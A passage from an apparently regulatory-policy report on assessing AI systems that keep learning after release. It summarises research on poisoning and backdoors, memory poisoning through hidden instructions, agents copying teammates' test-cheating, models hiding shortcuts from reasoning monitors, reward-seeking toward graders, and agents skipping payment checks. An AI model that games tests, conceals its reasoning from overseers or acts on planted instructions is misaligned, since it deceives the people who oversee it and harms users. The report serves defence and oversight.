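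where U is the system's update rule. In a frozen system U does nothing, so a hostile xₜ affects only the answer yₜ. In a learning system it also enters zₜ₊₁, and through that every later answer.

Suppose a supplier sends the veterinary practice a brochure with hidden text telling the assistant to remember that the practice prefers the supplier's flea treatment. A frozen assistant may produce one slanted summary. One that learns in context may stay biased until the conversation ends. An assistant that keeps a memory store may recommend the product in letters for months, even after the receptionist has deleted the brochure. One that updates a shared model could carry the preference to practices that never received the brochure, although a single record would rarely be enough.

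The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. According to CNN (2016), Tay was essentially one central program that people could reach through Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and it picked up new language from them. Before it was withdrawn, it posted praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack and said it had prepared for many types of abuse. But users could also tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed, which requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its reputation suggests. It is a better example of centralised learning, since a small group of users shaped the one program that everybody else was talking to.

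### Why the number of planted records matters more than their share

Research on the original training of language models gives reason to doubt that, when a company's model learns from a million records a day, the honest ones will drown out a few hundred bad ones. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data. These taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish, which is easy to measure.

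The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The dot product from the earlier calculation on forgetting helps explain why dilution fails. Let g_p be the gradient from a planted record and g_c the gradient from a clean one. With a fixed batch size, n planted and m clean records change the loss on the planted behaviour by an amount roughly proportional to

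−(n g_p · g_p + m g_c · g_p)

Clean records almost never contain the trigger, so they push the parameters in directions unrelated to it, and g_c · g_p is close to zero. The second term then disappears however large m is, and only n matters. If the attacker targets a question that many honest users also ask, their records push the parameters the opposite way, g_c · g_p is negative, and dilution should help. The calculation is rough because gradients change during training, but it indicates which attacks a large user base protects against.

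For a product that learns from a million records a day, 250 planted ones are 0.025% of one day's supply. If staff read a random sample of 1,000 records, the chance that it contains even one planted record is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Reviewers would have to read about 12,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing a hostile one, and they would then need to recognise it as hostile. If the product becomes ten times as popular, reviewers have to read ten times as many records for the same chance, but the attacker doesn't have to add any more. A rule that tolerates bad data below a fixed percentage therefore allows more hostile records as the system grows.

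It is less certain that the result carries over to learning in use. One piece of supporting evidence is that Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of planted examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

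However, an attacker who posts a web page controls every word of it, whereas the user of a product usually controls only the request and the rating. The company may also filter the log before training. Later updates on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor, although an attacker can respond by planting more examples. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their backdoors faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would remain after the safety training that normally follows. The number of planted examples probably still matters more than their share of the data when the attacker's trigger is something honest users never type, but the figure of 250 does not carry over because it was measured for one behaviour and one way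 of training.

### Poisoned feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of learning from users. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write requests and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones and used them to train open models with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 records came from the attacker.

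When given two statements about an invented animal, the model chose the attacker's false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. In a test with false financial news, the researchers mixed 100 hostile records with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an assessor who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

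The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual volumes of hostile records, the false facts and false news did not appear in its answers. In a preliminary trial with 5,000 hostile records out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was the vulnerable code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. If so, coding assistants that learn from accepted suggestions would be more exposed than chatbots that answer factual questions.

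The experiments used small models and did not limit how many ratings one person could contribute. A second training method gave much lower figures, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. The experiments show that ratings alone can change a shared model's behavior, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack on a commercial product would succeed.

### Poisoned memory

A store is easier to attack because the system does not average a stored note with thousands of others. It can retrieve the note and act on it, so one malicious note may be enough.

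In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. They inserted one hostile instruction into a tool's output during an early task and did not interfere again. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the instruction in at least one later task, when it could know of the instruction only through memory. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems.

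| Memory system | Simple attack | Attack tuned to the memory system | Memory already holding about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46 | 71 | 31 |
| Graphiti | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Letta | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Memora | 39 | 67 | 45 |

The last column comes from series that mixed all four kinds of work, so it is not directly comparable with the others. When Yang and colleagues ran the mixed series without the earlier conversations, the hostile instruction affected a larger share of later tasks in every system. Older memories compete with the planted one for retrieval, so a test on a newly installed assistant may exaggerate the danger to someone who has used it for a year.

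The systems differ mostly in what happens after storage, so an assessment that checked only whether they store hostile text would miss most of the difference. Four of the five saved some form of the simple attack in at least 97% of runs. With A-MEM, the agent then retrieved the saved text in 90% of later tasks and acted on it in 23% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks. With Graphiti, the agent was equally likely to act on the text after retrieving it, but it retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, so it acted on it in about 8% of all later tasks.

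In the mixed series of up to 60 tasks, the attack's effect faded in four systems, but in Letta it still appeared in about 15% of later tasks, even more than 30 tasks after the attack.

Current commercial models differ widely in how readily they save a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who had no access to the memory itself but could hide instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 false memories designed to affect its use of tools. When a separate program managed the memory, the false memory was stored, retrieved and used in 41% to 74% of conversations meant to test the assistant's behaviour, depending on the model.

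People already try this outside laboratories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links from email traffic. The prompts tried to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source, and many were attached to buttons offering to summarise a web page. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health and finance, and ready-made tools had made the technique easy to copy. Microsoft's figures count attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. The method also makes it harder to separate individual from shared learning, since one button can plant the same note in thousands of private memories.

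### How bad behaviour spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's output, so one agent can copy another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models, and some further tests on open models. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

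Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared file contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the file still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

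The agents in these experiments learned from their context windows, with no change to their weights, and much of the effect ended with the conversation. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All 3,055 agents tested on a second problem in the networks followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

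Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how misconduct spreads than of how often it starts. In real teams, the shared file might be kept for months or become training data, so a cheat in it could outlast the conversation. Cleaning up such a team means removing the cheat from everything the agents can read, because they can still read the method if it is only marked as rejected.

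### Defences and attackers who adapt

A developer can filter records before the system learns from them. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile records and wrongly discards 1% of honest ones. Out of a million records with 250 planted, it lets through two or three hostile records and discards about 10,000 honest ones, a loss most companies could tolerate. But the catch rate will soon fall if an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. If the filter catches only 30% of the reworded records, an attacker who sends 360 will get about 250 through.

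Yang and colleagues measured something similar by accident. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session and often lost the hostile instruction, so it stored the simple attack in only 61% of runs. That rose to 77% after an AI model had repeatedly revised the attack to target Mem0. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the storage of false memories but did not work reliably across models or against adaptive attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. It adds that saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. A defence's success rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

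Limits on each user's influence work well against the lone attacker in the feedback experiments. If each account can contribute at most five records to an update, an attacker needs 50 accounts to plant 250 records in one update. An attacker with a single account could instead spread the records over 50 updates, which takes about ten days if the model updates every five hours. The limit therefore needs to cover a long period, and the developer needs a way to detect accounts that belong to the same person. Such a limit does not protect the system's memory, where one document can be enough for an attack.

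Delaying updates gives the developer time to discover a hostile account and delete its records before the model learns from them. A delay would probably have helped with Tay, whose offensive posts were obvious within hours. A backdoor is harder to catch this way, because nothing unusual happens until someone uses the trigger. Delay also makes continual learning less useful, especially in a product that is valued for keeping up with the previous day's changes.

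*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that stopping training early reduced the effect of planted examples. But as with emergent misalignment, stopping too early may also keep the system from learning what the developer wanted.

If an attack succeeds, the developer can roll the system back to earlier weights. This is simple if the developer has kept them, but the developer also has to know when the attack began. If the planted records arrived on day 10 and someone notices on day 40, a rollback discards 30 days of useful learning, unless the developer can repeat the training without the suspect records.

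Deleting a false memory can also leave copies behind, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may write a new note about having done so. In the tuned attacks by Yang and colleagues, agents retrieved such copies, with or without the original, in 37% to 63% of the tasks where they retrieved any hostile content.

Records of where each memory came from make this kind of cleaning possible. In June, Microsoft (2026) described how its 365 Copilot assistant screens content before saving it, checks whether a request to save fits what the user wanted, and logs each change to memory in a form investigators can search. Microsoft also recommends assessing the risk again each time a memory is retrieved, since a note that was safe to store may become misleading later. It gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop.

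Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two further controls for learning systems in general. One would limit a system's accumulated experience to the range in which evaluators can still predict its behaviour. The other would pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that predictions are failing. They did not try either control on a deployed product, and they acknowledge that attackers make behaviour harder to predict. Evaluators can simulate typical users, but an attacker will look for a sequence of inputs that the simulation left out. However many attacks fail, a harmful state could still be reachable, and one successful attack would prove it.

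A reassessment needs to include attacks on the learning process as well as on the current version. An assessor can plant harmless marker instructions through channels open to outsiders, such as ratings, emails and shared files, and check over the following weeks whether they affect the system's answers. This measures the system's exposure to manipulation even if no real attacker has yet appeared.

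### Malicious use and how to observe it

People can use a system maliciously even when it has no faults. A fraudster who asks an assistant to write a persuasive letter to pensioners wants the assistant to work as well as possible. Officials cannot measure a user's intentions, but they can observe three factors that affect the likely harm.

| Indicator | What an assessor can record | How it can mislead |
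|---|---|---|
| Access | Number of users, identity checks, tools the system can operate, whether anyone can download the weights | Verified customers can misuse a system or lose control of their accounts |
| Capability | Results on dangerous tasks, with the safeguards on and off | Testers may try less hard than a determined criminal |
| Abuse found | Confirmed cases per million sessions, and what the users were attempting | The figure depends on how well the developer looks |

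The last indicator is the easiest to misread because it can rise when monitoring improves. If 100 sessions in every million are abusive and an improved monitor detects 40 of them instead of 20, reported abuse doubles even though users' behavior hasn't changed. A developer can correct for this by having staff stage a known number of abusive sessions and measuring what share the monitor catches. Microsoft's count of 50 promotional prompts has a similar limitation because it came from links in emails. It missed any button whose link nobody had emailed, so it gives only a minimum for how common the practice was.

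Access and capability also amplify each other's effect on risk. A model that can find weaknesses in software poses a limited risk if 20 vetted researchers use it on an isolated network. Giving the public access raises the risk immediately, even if the model stays the same. Making the weights downloadable raises it further, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

Much of this applies equally to a frozen system. A fraudster who can get a good letter from a frozen assistant gains little from one that learns. But learning can add to the risk. It can weaken refusals, even when the system learns from harmless data. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how someone might deliberately use a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons to gradually shift what a system refuses. They also describe a coding assistant that becomes skilled at breaking into software by helping a legitimate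 security researcher. If that assistant uses centralised learning, the skill becomes available to every other user, including people the researcher would never have helped.

Learning can also reduce misuse. A developer who discovers a new kind of fraud can, within hours, train the shared model to refuse to help with it, whereas a frozen product can still be used for that fraud until the next release. Whether this benefit outweighs the added risk of misuse depends on what the updates reward, since the victims of fraud are not the ones rating the model's responses.

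An assessor can measure how much learning adds to misuse by giving the same dangerous requests to the current system and to a frozen copy, like the one that helps a hospital diagnose drift. If the frozen copy helps with 12% of the requests and the current system with 15%, learning accounts for about three percentage points and the rest was there at release. Almost all of the risk from the coding agent described earlier, which had a memory of past strategies, came from learning. When the two versions of a product give similar results, changes in access and reports of abuse are better reasons to reassess it early than the amount it has learned.

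## When research finds a fault in a technique already in use

The fourth variable is new safety research, which can raise a product's assessed risk even when the product and its surroundings haven't changed. The finding about glass gave the regulator reason to think the old estimate of the cleaning robot's risk was too low, even though the robot was no more dangerous than it had been the day before.

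### How far one study should move an estimate

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that the robot misjudges the distance to glass at 2%. The regulator must also decide how much weight to give this estimate, since a guess deserves less than long experience does. Here it gets the weight of 50 past cases, as if inspectors had examined 50 similar robots and found the fault in one. Researchers then test 20 robots whose developers trained the vision model in the same way, and 12 have the fault. Adding these to the 50 assumed cases gives 13 faulty robots out of 70, or about 19%.

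The general formula also allows for robots that are only partly alike. If p is the old estimate, m its weight, and k the number of faulty systems among the n in the study, then

new estimate = (mp + ak) / (m + an)

where a runs from 0 (the study's systems have no bearing on this one) to 1 (each counts as much as a past case). The table starts from an estimate of 2% and applies the finding of 12 in 20.

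| Weight of the old estimate | Fully alike (a = 1) | Half alike (a = 0.5) | Barely alike (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 41% | 31% | 12% |
| 50 cases | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| 500 cases | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Giving the old estimate ten times as much weight has the same effect as treating the study as a tenth as relevant. A producer can therefore play down a finding by arguing either that the product has a long good record or that the study's systems were different. The second argument is often reasonable. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, the same training badly damaged one model and left another almost unchanged.

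Pooling can also make the estimate too low. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding 12 or more faulty robots among 20 would be less than one in a trillion. Either the earlier 50 robots differed from these 20, or the inspectors' tests could not detect the fault, perhaps because nobody put a glass door in front of the robots. If the tests could not detect the fault, the old inspections provide almost no information about it, and the estimate should be close to 60%. The regulator needs to find out what the old tests covered before using their results as a prior.

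A study of other robots gives the regulator a reason to test this one. If a test detects 90% of faulty robots and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, a robot with a 19% chance of having the fault before the test has a 2.5% chance after passing, which is close to the estimate from before the study. If it fails, the chance rises to 67%. One targeted test can therefore settle most of the doubt that the study raised, and it costs far less than repeating the whole assessment.

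### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Models of this kind reached the public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. A developer who sees a model planning to earn the reward without doing the task as intended may be tempted to penalise the plan during training.

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can train it to take them without mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, honest work earns the same reward 40% of the time, and the developer deducts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average and an openly planned shortcut earns 0.2, so the penalty seems to work. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention still earns 1, so training will favour this behaviour if the model ever tries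 it.

OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch shortcuts, but that training against its contents could quickly lead models to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. In the commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi concluded that developers should never train this way.

A second company published figures 19 months later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) say in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this happened by accident. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts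 in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not openly discussed in the written reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts. The number openly discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop must largely reflect a change in wording.

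Google had not used the run in a product, so nobody had to repair one in service. Developers rarely publish when they start or stop using a particular penalty, so it is hard to date the technique's adoption or count the products it affected. A regulator who read the finding would have to ask each developer whether its training had ever penalised the reasoning, on purpose or by accident. A developer that had not checked for accidental penalties could unknowingly give a wrong answer.

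### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

The second finding concerns a much more widely used technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic grader scores a model's work, for example by running tests on its code. RLVR was central to the reasoning models of late 2024 and to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Fifteen months later, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reported that RLVR can teach a model to seek the grader's approval instead of what the developer wanted.

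A model that seeks a grader's approval is hard to tell from one that shares the developer's aims, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

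The researchers used versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. It broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

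To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. They also did not test the version of o3 that customers used, which had received safety training. The study therefore gave no direct grounds for withdrawing that version, though a regulator could cite it when asking for the same test on released models.

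Repeating the tests from the original approval would not help much. A model that optimises for high scores is likely to do well on a test it recognises, and some models now reason about tests at length. Apollo Research found that, by the end of this kind of training, it was hard to tell in some scenarios whether a model had recognised that it was in an evaluation. The written reasoning is also only a partial guide. In tests aimed at this behaviour, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The two-copy test avoids some of these problems, but it requires permission to retrain the model, which outside assessors seldom have.

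Theory offers some guidance on which products to check first. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in one of 100 training environments earns a reward only there, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in all of them. With enough variety, that habit can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, for a fixed amount of computing power. If that is right, a general assistant that learns from many kinds of customer should be checked earlier than a tool that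 learns one narrow job. The prediction still needs testing on products that learn in use.

### Why learning in use makes a faulty technique worse

When a developer trains a product with a faulty technique and then freezes it, the damage stays as it was at release. If the product keeps learning by the same technique, the technique is applied again at every update, and the late version of o3 suggests how much difference the extra training can make.

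Some faults may worsen without limit. When models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, their written reasoning sometimes drifts into strange or seemingly meaningless language, which is harder for people to monitor. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proved that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows this drift to continue without bound, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning tasks for which its earlier training had not prepared it. A product that constantly meets new tasks could therefore be especially prone to this drift, although the experiments did not test deployed products.

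Frequent updates also make a slow response more harmful. A producer who reviews the literature every 90 days could miss a finding for nearly that long. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, up to 432 more releases could be trained with the faulty technique in that time. A producer of a frozen model could miss the finding for just as long, but the model would not get worse in the meantime.

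If a developer fixes the current model but leaves the reward, the filter or the grader unchanged, the next updates can bring the fault back. The developer therefore has to pause learning or correct the update process first, and then deal with what the model has already learned. Going back to older weights may not be enough, because the technique may have introduced the fault before release.

A producer with a working update process can distribute a correction quickly. Cursor adjusted Composer's reward once it noticed that the model was avoiding risky edits, and it could release a better version to customers within hours. Customers of a frozen product have to wait for its next release, and some may never install it. Continual learning can therefore speed up the repair, although it makes the period before anyone acts on a finding more dangerous.

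### How a finding reaches a regulator

The most direct approach is to require producers to read new safety research. The Future of Life Institute wanted this to be part of their legal duty to monitor their products. German law already had a general version of this duty, the *Produktbeobachtungspflicht*, which requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale.

A paper about a training technique is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows which products used it. Producers have that information and usually keep it secret, so they are well placed to judge whether a finding applies to their products. However, they also have an interest in deciding that a damaging paper does not apply. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a confidential list of the techniques behind each product, including those used in its updates, and a short written answer to each important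 finding. An inspector could later check those answers against the training records.

Liability can add pressure on producers. European product law allowed a producer to escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. The institute argued that producers of learning systems should not have this defence, because such systems are already known to develop in unforeseen ways. Without some such limit, a producer would be in a stronger legal position if research revealing a fault in its techniques came out just after the sale rather than before it.

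Incident reports instead start from harm and lead back to its cause. Besides customer reports, the institute suggested building in software that reports unusual patterns as they occur. Reports can reveal faults that no researcher has studied, but they depend on somebody noticing. A programmer may never learn that an assistant took a shortcut without saying so, and if the code fails months later, whoever reports it will probably describe an ordinary bug.

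Vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security, deals with faults found before they do harm. A researcher tells the producer privately, allows time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. The institute also proposed bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find faults. These arrangements work best for a flaw in one company's product. A flaw in a training technique may affect dozens of companies, and the researcher may not know which. If the researcher tells only one, the others remain exposed, but the flaw is unlikely to stay secret once all of them know. A regulator could pass such reports on to every producer whose list included the technique.

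### What aviation and medicine do

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and considers it likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive is binding and specifies which aircraft it covers, what their operators must do and by when.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators had inspected them. Alaska and United Airlines then found loose parts on other aircraft. The FAA approved a detailed inspection and maintenance procedure on 24 January, and aircraft that had completed it began returning to service two days later.

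The FAA reasoned as in the glass example, with a strong assumption that the aircraft were alike. One failure was enough to justify the order because the aircraft shared a design, the possible harm was severe and an inspection could show whether each one had the fault. The FAA also knew which aircraft had the panel. An AI regulator could issue a similar order, but without records of training techniques it would not know whom to send it to. A learning product would also need more than one inspection, since later updates could reintroduce the fault.

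Medicines regulators are more used to uncertain causes. The institute pointed to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database of suspected side effects, as a model. The agency used it in its review of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which the EU authorised on 29 January 2021. By 22 March, the database contained 86 reports of blood clots in unusual places, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine, or about one report for every 290,000 people. Roughly 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials behind the authorisation, so at that rate there was only about a 4% chance that even one such case would occur among them.

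By 4 April the database had 222 reports from about 34 million people, nearly twice the earlier rate. Some of the increase could have come from publicity, which makes doctors more likely to recognise and report a condition. On 7 April, the agency concluded that unusual clots with low blood platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect. It kept the vaccine on the market because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it told doctors and patients which symptoms to look for.

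An order to every affected producer makes sense when a technique has a clear fault and a reliable test exists. For reward-seeking, where the evidence comes from a few models and the effect varies in strength, the medical approach fits better. The regulator collects reports, compares products and can issue a warning while it investigates. But medical regulators have an advantage over AI regulators, because doctors can usually say which drug a patient took, and every dose of it has the same composition. A report about a learning product is much less useful if it does not identify the version, and in some products that version will have existed for only a few hours.

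### False alarms and results that do not replicate

A duty to act on research could overwhelm everyone involved. Suppose 300 possibly relevant papers appear in a year, and six describe faults that a product really has. A careful reader picks out five of those six and 10% of the others, about 34 papers in total. If each one led to a full reassessment, the product would be reassessed about every 11 days, and about 85% of the reassessments would be for faults it did not have. If each paper led first to the targeted test described earlier, which catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound products, only seven or eight would need a closer look.

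First reports also tend to overstate an effect, because researchers are more likely to notice and publish striking results. The best-known rate for emergent misalignment, for example, came from questions chosen for their interesting answers and was more than three times the rate on questions fixed in advance. In the robot example, finding faults in 12 of the 20 robots would be much weaker evidence if the researchers had chosen those 20 because customers had complained about them.

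One attempt to replicate the work on reward-seeking has already failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not show that the o3 result was wrong. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something else in how OpenAI trained o3. For a regulator, the result mainly lowers *a*, the measure of how alike two systems are. The use of RLVR in training is not enough reason by itself to assume that a product seeks reward.

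The formula also keeps a regulator from overreacting to either result. The many versions of o3 came from one training run, so they count as one case, not dozens. If the regulator starts with an estimate of 2% and gives it the weight of 50 cases, the o3 case raises the estimate to 3.9%, and the negative result for Olmo then lowers it to 3.8%. A regulator with no real experience of the fault should give its starting estimate much less weight, and both results would then change it more. The calculation is also crude because it treats a fault as either present or absent. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points before training that taught it to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

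Waiting for confirmation also has risks. The Olmo result came more than four months after the original paper, and at its fastest pace Cursor could have shipped about 600 releases in that time. How long a regulator can safely wait depends on how bad the fault would be and how easily someone could undo it. A cheap test or a temporary pause in learning needs much less evidence than a withdrawal.

Hasty repairs can do more harm than the original fault. If a developer reads that models take shortcuts and responds by penalising any mention of them, it would be using a technique that Google and OpenAI warn about. Producers may also resist a repair or do only part of it, because, by Koller's proof, limiting the drift in a model's language also limits its expected reward.

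Developers may be able to make more precise repairs if they can find which training data caused a problem. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the research company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that preserved the wider gains from training. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods. The developer of a product that keeps learning would need to keep the records behind every update to attempt the same, but privacy rules or a customer's request may require it to delete some of them.

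## Many copies that learn separately

With decentralised learning, each copy of a system learns separately, so there is "no longer a single model to reassess" (Future of Life Institute, 2020). If a regulator suspects a fault, the producer can hand over only the version it shipped, which now differs from every customer's copy. Each copy may also contain private information that its owner does not want an assessor to see.

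Testing a few copies would be enough if they all stayed much alike, so it matters how far they drift apart.

### How different the copies become

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave the same models different harmless conversations to remember. In some, a user asked for kindness after a painful event. In others, a user described harm from feedback that had let errors through. Each model wrote its own notes, and the researchers added them to a new session. With notes from users who wanted rigour, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1% without memory. With notes from users who wanted kindness, it missed 22% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 16%. Two customers who made these different but reasonable requests would have assistants that err in opposite directions.

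The differences were more serious when the agents could take actions. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, users told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. Two Claude models then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including large payments. Without memory, they skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time, but with their own notes, they skipped it 35% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

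Those conversations were scripted, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the real chatbot histories of 38 people, who averaged 90 queries each over two weeks. When models received a memory profile of the user, overly agreeable personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. These averages do not measure how much one user's assistant differs from another's. But the two models tested on political explanations also leaned towards each user's views when they could infer them, which would make a liberal's assistant and a conservative's explain politics more differently.

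Individual copies can diverge while the group stays predictable. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. When they gave an agent another agent's accumulated memories, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Yet 32 of 37 measures of the society, such as how often contacts turned into lasting relationships, were stable across runs. The memory swaps all involved the same unusually authoritarian agent, and the agents had no work to do, so the figures may not apply to office assistants.

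An average refusal rate can also hide a dangerous copy. If 99 copies refuse 98% of dangerous requests and one refuses 10%, the average is still about 97%. In federated learning, copies train on private data and send only their parameter changes to a server, which averages them. Oh and Bui (2026) point out in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that the server cannot see what each copy produces. They examined twelve benchmarks and found that the ones built for federated systems give little information about behaviour, and the ones that measure behaviour need access that the privacy rules forbid. Their paper classifies possible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

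### Auditing a random sample

The institute suggested that producers could make audits a condition of sale. A warranty or contract would require owners to let assessors anonymously examine a random sample of copies.

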